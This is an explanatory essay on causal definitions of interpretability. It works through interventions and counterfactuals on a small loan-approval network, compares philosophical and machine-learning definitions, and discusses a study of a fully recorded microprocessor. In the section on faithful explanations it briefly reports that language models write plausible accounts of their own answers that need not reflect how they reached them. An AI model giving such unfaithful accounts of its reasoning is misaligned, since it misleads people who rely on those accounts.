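# Causal definitions of interpretability: explanations as information about how changes to the input change a model's output

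## Networks, interventions and the question of what explains an output

Interpretability research, which many in the field also call explainability, tries to find out why a trained artificial intelligence model produces the outputs it does. Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. In one family of answers, which comes from the theory of causation, explaining an output means giving someone information about what would have changed it. This view needs a few ideas from philosophy and statistics, and it relies on the fact that every neural network already has the form of a causal model.

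### A trained network as a fixed function

A neural network is a large formula that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of an application form, and computes other numbers from it. The computation is done by simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by constants, called *weights*, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that returns 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The number that a unit produces on a given input is its *activation*. Later units take it as part of their input, and the last layer produces the output.

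Training sets the weights. A procedure adjusts them again and again until the outputs on a large stock of examples come close to the desired ones. Then the adjusting stops, and from that point the weights are the same for every input while the activations differ from one input to the next. The trained network is a fixed function. For a language model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it as

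p(next token | text so far) = f_θ(text so far)

where a token is a word or a piece of one, θ stands for the weights, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. The model they studied has about 7 billion parameters, that is, weights and similar constants.

Anyone who has a network's weights can run an input and inspect every weight, activation and multiplication. When networks were small, this was enough to explain their behaviour. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that Rumelhart and colleagues inspected each weight and activation of their network in 1986 and could see what rule it had learned. With billions of weights, the same inspection doesn't show why the model answered as it did. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in an obvious sense already know all the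 low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, but that these facts typically don't help them understand the principles behind its behaviour. Developers have the same problem. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, writes that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### Variables, interventions and counterfactuals

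The causal vocabulary is easiest to learn on something that is not a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. A *variable* is anything that can take different values: the gas knob can stand at 0 (off), 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), and the meat can be raw, rare, medium or well done, again numbered 0 to 3. Three equations describe how the grill works:

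- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables together with equations of this kind, each of which determines the variable on its left from other variables. Some variables have no equation because their values come from outside the model. Here these are the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill. If the gas is connected, the knob is turned to 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

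Now suppose that someone sets the flame to low by other means (the encyclopedia's example is kerosene and a match). To represent this, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays at 3 because it does not depend on the flame. This is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value while everything that does not depend on it stays the same. It is usually written do(Flame = 1). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a suitably external causal process with no essential connection to human action.

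Setting a variable differs from seeing its value. Someone who sees a low flame on an untouched grill can conclude that the knob is at low, but someone who has set the flame to low directly can conclude nothing about the knob. The difference matters for *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. "If the flame had been set to low, the meat would have been rare" is true of the grill because of the altered equations. On this approach, one can calculate a counterfactual from the equations.

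For most systems, the equations of a causal model are unknown. An epidemiologist has to estimate them from data, and may need a randomised trial to carry out a single intervention. With a neural network, the equations are already known. Its computation graph, the diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it, is a causal graph. In McGrath and colleagues' account, the inputs are the variables set from outside, the activations and outputs are the variables that have equations, and the equations are the formulas that the network computes. If a network also uses random numbers, they are added as further outside variables. Researchers can choose how much of the network each variable covers. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), for example, a variable can correspond to a whole layer.

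Intervening on a network is routine. McGrath and colleagues gave their model prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced the output of one layer with the values the layer had produced on a different prompt, let the rest of the computation run, and measured how much the score of the model's top answer changed. They remark that the difficulties are almost the opposite of those in ordinary causal research. The investigator knows the causal model with complete certainty and can read every variable at once, but the model is enormous and, apart from the inputs and outputs, its parameters have no obvious meaning.

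The causal model describes the network's computation, not the world that the network was trained on. If a network's output depends causally on a field marked "debt", changing the number in that field can change the output. This implies nothing about whether debt makes people default, or whether the network has learned anything about why they do.

### The loan example

All of this fits into a network small enough to check by hand. A bank's model receives three facts about an applicant, each coded as 0 or 1: I (high income), D (high debt) and G (a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not). The model approves the loan when

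(I and not D) or G

that is, when the applicant has a high income without high debt, or has a guarantor, or both.

Network A computes this rule with two threshold units. The inner unit, h, takes I with weight 1 and D with weight −1. The output unit takes h and G, each with weight 1. Both have a threshold of 1:

- h = 1 if I − D is at least 1, otherwise h = 0
- approve if h + G is at least 1, otherwise refuse

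There are eight possible applicants, and the network approves five of them.

| I (high income) | D (high debt) | G (guarantor) | h | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |

The two lines that define network A are already a structural causal model, with I, D and G set from outside. The network refuses an applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor. Setting D to 0 gives I − D = 1, so h becomes 1 and the decision flips to approval. The changed applicant is a *counterfactual input*, a changed version of an input used to find out what the model would have answered instead. Setting h to 1 directly, while I and D stay as they are, also flips the decision, but no applicant could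 produce this state, since h is 0 for everyone with high debt.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on a February 2025 judgment, an Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, good enough for the customer to understand and challenge it, but did not equate this with disclosing the formula. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawyer's summary, says the customer can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles instead of disclosure of the algorithm.

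### Three questions in one

"Why did it say that?" can mean several things. A refused applicant usually wants to know what in their application led to *this output*. For the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor, a good answer mentions the debt, the missing guarantor, or both. A regulator may care more about *the model in general*, and for network A the answer is the rule itself, which covers all eight applicants. Someone else may ask about *training*, such as how the model came to have a weight of −1 on debt. That answer lies in the examples and the procedure that produced the weights, not in the table or the two equations, and the relevant "what if" concerns different training data. Influence functions, which Mueller and colleagues date to 2017, trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

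An answer to one of these questions may not help answer another. McGrath and colleagues overwrote the output of a layer and found that a later layer often increased its own contribution and compensated for part of the loss. This spare capacity seems to have no benefit in ordinary use, because nobody overwrites layers then. They suggest, using a distinction from the biologist Tinbergen, that the benefit may have arisen during training. If weight updates occasionally broke a component, a network with a backup would have performed better. They stress that this is conjecture, but it illustrates how a feature of a network might be explained by its history and not by its present use.

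Hase and Shen, who summarised 70 papers on interpretability, complain that papers scoring the importance of each part of an input rarely say what the score describes. It might describe one trained model with fixed weights, the range of models that a training procedure tends to yield, or the task itself, whatever model solves it. As a result, they find, it is hard to compare more than a couple of methods on any one question. The causal view of explanation is clearest when the weights are held fixed, because the equations are then known and the question is what would have changed the output.

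### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank sends refused applicants a letter that says, "Had your debt been low, we would have approved the loan." This is true for the applicant with a high income, high debt and no guarantor, but false for the applicant who differs only in having a low income. As the table shows, the network would still refuse that applicant if the debt were low. A loan officer would find the letter convincing in both cases.

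Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately describes how the model reached its output. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the judge could at least discount an obviously bad one.

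Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality are no evidence of faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people in their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at judging when to rely on the model, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. This problem matters in practice for language models, which can write fluent accounts of their own answers. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the interpretability researcher Peter Hase told Filan the field has learned that these accounts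 can sound very plausible without being how the model arrived at the answer.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is normally much simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong somewhere. The rule "The bank lends to people with a high income or a guarantor" gives the right decision for seven of the eight applicants and fails for the one with a high income, high debt and no guarantor. That might be accurate enough for many purposes. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found for real models, and ask instead for ways to say when one is faithful enough to use. It is unclear whether a rule that got all eight applicants right would be fully faithful to network A or would also have to mention h. The answer depends on what "how the model reached its output" includes, and they found no standard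 definition of it in the literature.

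## The causal definition of an explanation

One philosophical account of explanation carries over to neural networks with little change. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis argues that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". He gives the example of a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had its own causes, which were also causes of the crash, so the history extends back through the driver's upbringing to the birth of his grandmother. In Lewis's view, people who argue over whether the tyre or the drinking was "the" cause agree about this history but disagree about which part of it matters for their purposes.

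Naming a cause is only one way to give such information. An explainer can also trace a chain of causes, say that the process involved negative feedback without knowing what the parts were, or say that two things happened together by coincidence. For Lewis, a statement gives information if it rules out at least some hypotheses about how the event came about. He finds a little information even in the old joke about the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". If the doctor is right, we can rule out the hypothesis that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give people a real sedative afterwards. An explanation can therefore be more or less complete, and nobody ever has all of it.

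James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) bases its account of explanation on interventions. On this account, an explanation answers what-if-things-had-been-different questions by letting us work out how the thing explained would have changed if some factor had been set to another value. The gas grill's equations explain the rare meat in this sense because they give the state of the meat for every position of the knob.

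Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, cite Woodward and apply the idea to networks, writing that explanations must be causal models. They say that someone who asks for an explanation of a network's decision is asking which changes to the input would change the output and which would not. If a network "recognised a pedestrian because it saw a head", then removing the head from the image should change the probability that it detects a pedestrian. Saying that a particular neuron caused the detection could be correct but still be a poor explanation, because people don't think about pedestrians in terms of neurons. Harradon and colleagues therefore trained auxiliary networks to compress an image classifier's activations into a few features that a person might recognise, and built a causal model from them.

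They measure the effect of setting a variable as the probability of an output after the intervention minus its probability without one, then average this difference over the values the variable is likely to take. The loan example illustrates the first step. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, network A approves 5/8 of them. Giving everyone a guarantor raises this to 1, an effect of 3/8. Setting everyone's debt to low raises it only to 6/8, an effect of 1/8. These figures describe the model in general, but for the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor, either change alone turns refusal into approval.

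Peter Hase's version puts more weight on what happens between input and output. His doctoral thesis, *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models* (Hase, 2024), describes the goal as accurate causal models of AI that use concepts familiar to people and inform them about the long chains of events behind an output. In slides with the same title, Hase calls a model interpretable if we can form accurate beliefs about how it works, meaning the causal chains that lead to its outputs. Test data can show that a system gives good answers on the test cases, but people also want to verify that it reaches them in a reasonable and safe way. Hase writes that a model's weights would be a complete explanation only in a limited sense, since a person can't use them to predict when the system will fail.

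For a network with fixed weights, Lewis's "information" and Woodward's what-if questions combine into a fairly exact definition of an explanation. Let f be the function the network computes and x its input. To explain the output f(x) is to give someone information about f(x′) for changed inputs x′, that is, about which changes would have changed the output and which would not. The explanation is faithful to the extent that this information is true.

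The loan example shows that explanations can give different amounts of such information. Suppose someone knows only that network A refused the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor. The other seven decisions are unknown, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible tables. "With low debt you would have been approved" settles one more decision and leaves 64 tables. "A guarantor is always enough" alone settles four and leaves 8. The full rule leaves one. This count assumes that the recipient can work out what each statement implies, which is reasonable with eight applicants but unrealistic with a large model.

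### Where causal history and input changes come apart

Lewis would often give the same explanation as Harradon and colleagues, but not always. For example, an applicant with a high income and high debt might expect a refusal because of the debt and so persuade her sister to act as guarantor. Network A approves the loan, but would have refused it without the sister. The approval therefore depended on the guarantor, and the guarantor depended on the debt. Lewis counts anything that leads to an event through a series of such steps as a cause, so someone who explains the approval by its causal history can truthfully mention the debt. But if we set D to 0, the network still approves, whether or not the sister signs, so someone who explains the approval by changes to the input should say that the debt made no difference.

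The causal history of a decision also includes things that information about changed inputs does not: the value of the inner unit h, the weight of −1 on debt, the training that produced this weight, and whatever led the applicant into debt. Suppose we replaced network A with a single unit that gives 1 point for a high income, −1 for high debt and 2 for a guarantor, and approves at 1 point or more. All eight decisions would stay the same, so everything true about the effects of changing the inputs would still be true, although h would no longer exist. Hase's definition suggests that a good explanation has to reflect the difference between network A and its replacement.

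A definition based on input changes handles absences more easily than Lewis's does. His causal histories consist of events, and a refused applicant's missing guarantor is not an event, so he has to include it as negative information about what the history does not contain. For the network, G = 0 is a value like any other. However, an approved applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor would still have been approved if any single input had changed, and it would be odd to conclude that nothing explains the approval.

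### An argument from four premises

The case for defining explanations by changes to the input can be set out as follows.

1. An explanation of an output tells us why the model gave this output rather than another.
2. To do that, it must tell us what would have made the difference.
3. Interventions settle what makes a difference.
4. Anyone who can run a network can change its input exactly and keep everything else fixed.

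If all four premises hold, information about how changes to the input change the output explains the output, and we can check that information by experiment. The premises don't rule out other kinds of explanation. An experimenter can set h as exactly as D, so the fourth premise doesn't favor inputs over internal variables.

Lewis illustrates the kind of question in the first premise by asking why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The answer is that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes of the trip, but it would be a wrong answer because it would equally have been among the causes of a trip to any of the other cities. The words "rather than" limit the answer to the part of the causal history that differs between what happened and the alternative. Tim Miller's 2019 survey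 of research on how people explain things to each other made it well known in AI that people's why-questions are usually contrastive, even when they leave the alternative unspoken.

Some requests for an explanation involve no contrast, though. An engineer who asks how network A handles debt may be satisfied to hear that it subtracts D from I and compares the result with a threshold. A defender of the premise can break this answer into smaller contrasts, such as why h was 0 rather than 1, and that works for a network of two units. But these contrasts are about the network's internals, which a definition in terms of inputs and outputs doesn't cover. It seems better to concede that the definition covers why-questions about outputs, and that how-questions need some other account.

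Chance raises a different problem for explanations that use "rather than". Lewis holds that we can explain a chance event, since it has causes, but not why a chance process had one result rather than another, because the history up to that point would have been the same either way. Language models commonly choose the next token by a random draw from the probabilities they have computed. We could treat the random number as another outside variable and correctly say that it made the difference, but people rarely want to know that. It is more useful to explain the probability and leave the draw unexplained, as Harradon and colleagues do when they ask how the probability of detecting a pedestrian would have changed.

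The second premise depends on what "made the difference" means. According to the covering-law model, which Lewis describes as long the leading approach and associates above all with Carl Hempel, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. The standard counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and we can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Statements about differences have the same problem. When estimating heights from shadows, it is reasonable to say, "If the shadow had been 5 metres long, the pole would have been 5 metres tall."

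Lewis answers that an effect can help to guarantee its cause without causing it, and he excludes counterfactuals that reason backwards from effect to cause. Interventions lead to the same conclusion and provide a way to test it. Shining a lamp on the far half of the shadow does not change the pole's height, but sawing the pole in half shortens the shadow. In the loan example, someone who learns that network A refused an applicant with a high income and no guarantor can infer that the debt was high, but the refusal did not cause the debt.

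Researchers can make the flagpole mistake without noticing. They often work out what an internal feature of a language model represents by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common. Hase pointed out to Filan that this analysis would still be only correlational even if it covered all of the training data. For example, a unit might respond only to debt but feed into no other unit. Researchers would label it correctly, but changing its value would never change the model's decision.

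We can defend the third premise against the objection that a network contains no causes by distinguishing the mathematical function from a computer that runs it. Nothing causes the function to assign "refuse" to high income, high debt and no guarantor, because that is a fact of arithmetic, like the fact that 7 is prime. But the refusal on a particular afternoon was an event, and one of its causes was the 1 that a clerk typed in the debt field. Lewis draws a related distinction when he discusses Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has certain antibodies. The antibodies don't cause the immunity, because having them is what his immunity consists in. Lewis grants that this explains something, but he denies that it explains an event, so his thesis doesn't cover it. The thesis doesn't cover a bare fact about f either, but it does cover facts about every run of the network, since Lewis extends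 it to kinds of events, which we explain by saying what their causal histories have in common.

The reply works, but the word "causal" adds less to the definition than one might expect. As long as we only set inputs, an intervention means calculating f at another point, and we can list the results without mentioning causes. Causal vocabulary becomes useful when some variables depend on others, as h depends on debt, or as the sister's signature did.

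Some why-questions also have answers that name no cause. Suppose someone asks why network A did not refer a doubtful applicant to a human loan officer. The network has only two outputs, so no change to the input could have led to a referral. Lewis discusses a similar case in physics, where a collapsing star stops because the laws of nature allow no more collapsed state. He counts this answer as negative information, namely that nothing caused the star to stop except the causes of the collapse itself.

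Networks differ most from car crashes on the fourth premise. Nobody can repeat the crash with a new tyre and everything else unchanged, but we can run network A again with D at 0 as often as we like. Even an exact experiment, though, may test the wrong thing. Stephen Casper illustrates this with a parable in *EIS II*, part of a series of posts on interpretability for engineers. It is based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image-recognition service often misclassified black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher, Alice, skilfully analyses the network and identifies the neurons and weights that seem responsible. Another researcher edits the model according to Alice's hypothesis, and it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few black people are in it, and suggests more representative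 data. Retraining the model on such data mostly fixes the problem.

Alice and Bob are invented, so their story is not evidence of how often either approach succeeds, although Casper reports that the gap in the data was real. Google also chose a different remedy from Bob's. According to a reader's comment under the post, at least as of 2018 the company had stopped its service from labelling anything a gorilla. Still, the parable shows that the most useful cause of an output can lie in training. Lewis's definition covers this, since the training data belong to the causal history as much as the driver's upbringing does. A definition that holds the weights fixed leaves the training data out. We could widen it by treating the training data as the input to a larger process, but then the fourth premise would no longer hold in practice, because every change would require retraining the model and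 reproducing every random choice made during training.

### Rival definitions

Many researchers define interpretability without mentioning what would have changed an output. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define their subject as using models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". On this definition, the model is a tool for learning about the domain. They want the model to fit the data well (predictive accuracy), the interpretation to capture what the model has learned (descriptive accuracy), and the result to give a particular audience insight into its problem (relevancy). For example, a doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking a classifier for racial discrimination.

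Murdoch and colleagues also separate interpretable machine learning from causal inference, and say that interpretable machine learning generally describes non-causal relationships. They mean relationships among the things that the data describe, such as borrowers and their debts. This doesn't contradict the causal definition, which concerns only the network's own computation. The two definitions overlap on descriptive accuracy, because changing the inputs is an obvious way to check what a model has learned.

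The textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives two short definitions of the term. Miller's is "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision", and the other is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Under the causal definition these are closely related, since someone who knows what would have changed the output can predict the output for changed inputs. But the two can differ, since a person might predict network A's decisions perfectly from long experience without knowing that it has an inner unit.

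In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher distinguish explanation from interpretation. They argue that existing accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science apply to neural networks as they do to anything else, so networks are explainable even when nobody understands the explanation. Interpretation is a further step that turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The philosopher Tim Raez treats the link between philosophy of science and machine learning as less settled, and asks whether explanations in machine learning fit a known type or form a new one.

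Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) offer the most recent and most formal of the rival definitions in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They argue that existing definitions provide no way to test a model for interpretability or to build an interpretable one. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires that something stay the same under a transformation.

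- *Inference equivariance*: the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and predicting from there gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- *Information invariance*: a much smaller summary of the input keeps everything that is relevant to the output.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's variables mean what the user's words mean.
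- *Structural invariance*: the model has a form that the user can reason with.

Network A does reasonably well on these conditions. A user has only eight predictions to get right. The pair (h, G) keeps everything that the decision depends on, and if all eight applicants are equally common, it carries about 1.8 bits of information instead of 3, a modest reduction because there was little to compress. The third condition requires the bank and the applicant to mean the same thing by "high debt". The fourth holds even for someone who can only reason by adding up points, because the scheme of 1, −1 and 2 points reproduces all the decisions. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, the fourth condition fails for a student who thinks only in weighted sums and so cannot represent a model that responds when exactly one of two inputs is on. A researcher with a wider range of mental models can represent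 it.

Barbiero and colleagues regard the ability to predict outputs as essential but not sufficient, partly because nobody could check it directly for a large model. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions, which is far too many to test. They wrongly say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. The causal definition starts from counterfactuals, whereas in their scheme counterfactuals are questions that a user can put to a model that is already interpretable. Their scheme also depends on a description of how the user thinks, which they take as given. Finding that out for a real loan applicant might be harder than explaining the decision. They say it is a hypothesis that the four conditions are enough.

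Others see no need for a general definition. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that interpretability depends on the domain, so no all-purpose definition is possible, and recommends building models simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Casper once drafted a definition of an interpretability tool as any method that helps to predict or describe something new about a system, but he later stopped caring about definitions. He argues that for an engineer, a test score, an input that makes the model fail, a known bias in the data and a detailed account of some neurons are all simply information that may help to improve the model.

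This makes some sense, because a developer who wants to repair a model has no reason in principle to prefer one kind of information. But it gives up the distinction between description and explanation, which philosophers of science on all sides have wanted to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a guidebook entry that may accurately describe a bird's appearance but explain nothing about the bird that interests biologists. Similarly, "the network approves five applicants out of eight" is accurate and might help an engineer, but it doesn't tell a refused applicant why they were refused.

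The table compares what would count as an explanation, under each view, of network A's decision to refuse the applicant with high income, high debt and no guarantor.

| View | What would explain the refusal |
|---|---|
| Lewis | Any truth about how the refusal came about, including the debt, the value of h, the weight of −1, the training data and the reason the applicant borrowed |
| Woodward; Harradon and colleagues | "Low debt or a guarantor would have led to approval; a low income would have changed nothing" |
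| Miller | The cause that separates this refusal from an approval, in a form the applicant understands |
| Hase | "The debt cancelled the income, so h stayed at 0, and no guarantor made up for it" |
| Murdoch and colleagues | A pattern in the repayment data that the network learned, for example that indebted people without guarantors default more often |
| Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher | The full calculation explains it; the one-line rule is an interpretation of that explanation |
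| Barbiero and colleagues | The rule itself, provided that the applicant shares its terms and can apply it |
| Casper, in *EIS II* | Whatever helps someone to do something about it |

Most of these answers could appear together in one letter to the applicant. The disagreement is sharper for the applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor. It may be true that people with high debt default more often, and the network may have learned this pattern. But under the causal definition, the pattern doesn't explain this refusal, for the same reason that the bank's letter about debt was false for this applicant.

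## Why a full record of the computation is not understanding

For network A, reading the computation and understanding it come to nearly the same thing. The network consists of two equations, and someone who has read them can say why it refuses any given applicant. It is tempting to think that a large network differs only in how long the reading takes. The argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who has the network can read every weight and every activation.
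2. These values fix the output.
3. Whoever knows what fixes an output understands why the network produced it.

The first two steps are true, at least if we count any random numbers among the values. The third is false. For each token, a network performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. McGrath and colleagues' model has 7 billion weights, so it performs about 14 billion operations per token. Someone who followed one operation per second without a break would need more than 440 years for a single token. They could then confirm that the model's answer about Honus Wagner's sport followed from its weights, but they would have to start again to find out whether the answer would have been different for another player.

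So the third step confuses two kinds of knowing. Someone can have a record that implies the answer to every question about the computation and still be unable to work those answers out. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that they know of nobody who feels that they grasp how a trained network's processing works. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the computer scientist Jason Yosinski says that to claim some understanding of the image classifier AlexNet, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". The 7-billion-weight model has more than a hundred times as many weights.

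### A chip with every transistor on record

Computers might be able to analyse a full record that people read too slowly to understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal how something works if data were unlimited. They used a device that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out the wiring of its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal.

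They knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which can add them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. An engineer can explain most of this without mentioning any particular transistor. The table compares the result of each analysis with what engineers know.

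| Analysis | Result | Known design |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their wiring | Several "types" in a regular layout | There is one physical type of transistor |
| Disable transistors one at a time | Some stop only one of the games | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to certain brightness levels | These transistors have no direct connection with pixel brightness |
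| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak in most pairs, strong across the group | The underlying interactions are very simple |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |
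| Reduce all activity to six signals | Some follow the chip's clock and its read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The second analysis matters most for the causal view, because disabling a transistor is an intervention. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) For a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong, there is a true counterfactual: if it had been stuck on, Donkey Kong would not have started and the other two games would have. But the transistors carry out small tasks such as adding binary digits, which one game happened to need as it started up.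 Jonas and Kording call the causal relationship "incredibly superficial" and doubt that it would carry over to other games. True information about what would have changed an outcome can evidently make a poor explanation if it concerns variables at the wrong scale.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* jokingly describes a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The neuropsychologist finds that the ones with no picture all have damaged video cards, and concludes that the video card is necessary for video.

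Critics of the chip study have mostly accepted its results. In the forum post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Subutai considers the conclusion obvious and complains that Jonas and Kording offer no good alternative. Jonas writes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that the study's goal was to highlight what goes wrong when people apply current methods to large datasets from computing systems. He and Kording also make some suggestions, such as experiments that isolate a single computation and methods that look for a hierarchy.

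In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster makes a more serious objection, that Jonas and Kording did not consider direct stimulation, which neuroscientists also use. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor and observe the output, then do the same with a handful of transistors and recognise the logic gates, then move on to a small circuit such as an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, this might lead to a description that would satisfy an electrical engineer. Benster only imagines the procedure, but it seems plausible for a chip. It relies on someone being able to recognise an adder, and Jonas and Kording likewise say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. As Benster says, nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules to find. The same doubt applies to a trained network, since nobody designed its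 parts.

Jonas and Kording raise the objection that a brain is not a processor. They agree that one should be cautious about generalising, but see little reason to expect their methods to work better on a brain. Their chip experiment had a limitation that network research does not share. The simulator was too slow for playing the games and lacked the hardware for a player's input, so they could only study the chip starting up, and the input never varied within a game. They write that disabling transistors would have told them far more if they could also have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. With a network, researchers can choose the input and intervene on its internals in the same experiment. Keeping a full record and damaging one part at a time failed on the chip, but there are many other experiments to try.

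They also recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Hase told Filan that some interpretability researchers now build networks that look like black boxes but compute something they chose in advance, and then check whether a method can find it.

### Which kind of transparency a record gives

The full-record argument sounds better than it is because people often call a system transparent when they can see all of it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model has *simulatability* if a person can use its parameters to work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for example whether we can prove that it will converge to a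 unique solution.

Network A is simulatable, since a decision takes two short sums. It is also decomposable, because h stands for a high income that high debt does not cancel. The record of a large language model has neither property. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks that human limits keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. If we allow an hour, 440 years is almost four million times too long. The record also gives the value of each activation but not what it stands for, and it contains nothing about training. According to Lipton, even a linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

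*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm the program carries out, and *structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the data and the hardware. A list of every value computed for one prompt provides most of this run transparency, which can help find errors that neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal. For example, when balloons carry telescopes to high altitudes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the measurements.

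Creel argues that a system can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Given a network's weights, we could in principle trace how every neuron responds to a new image and so predict how the network will classify it. We would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so in her terms we would lack functional transparency.

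Collecting more records does not obviously help. A program can have one path that anyone can follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message, without being transparent as a whole. Creel thinks we should ask for knowledge of the parts and their relations, rather than the ability to follow every path. That knowledge would let someone predict how the system will treat inputs that nobody has traced.

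### The table of all answers

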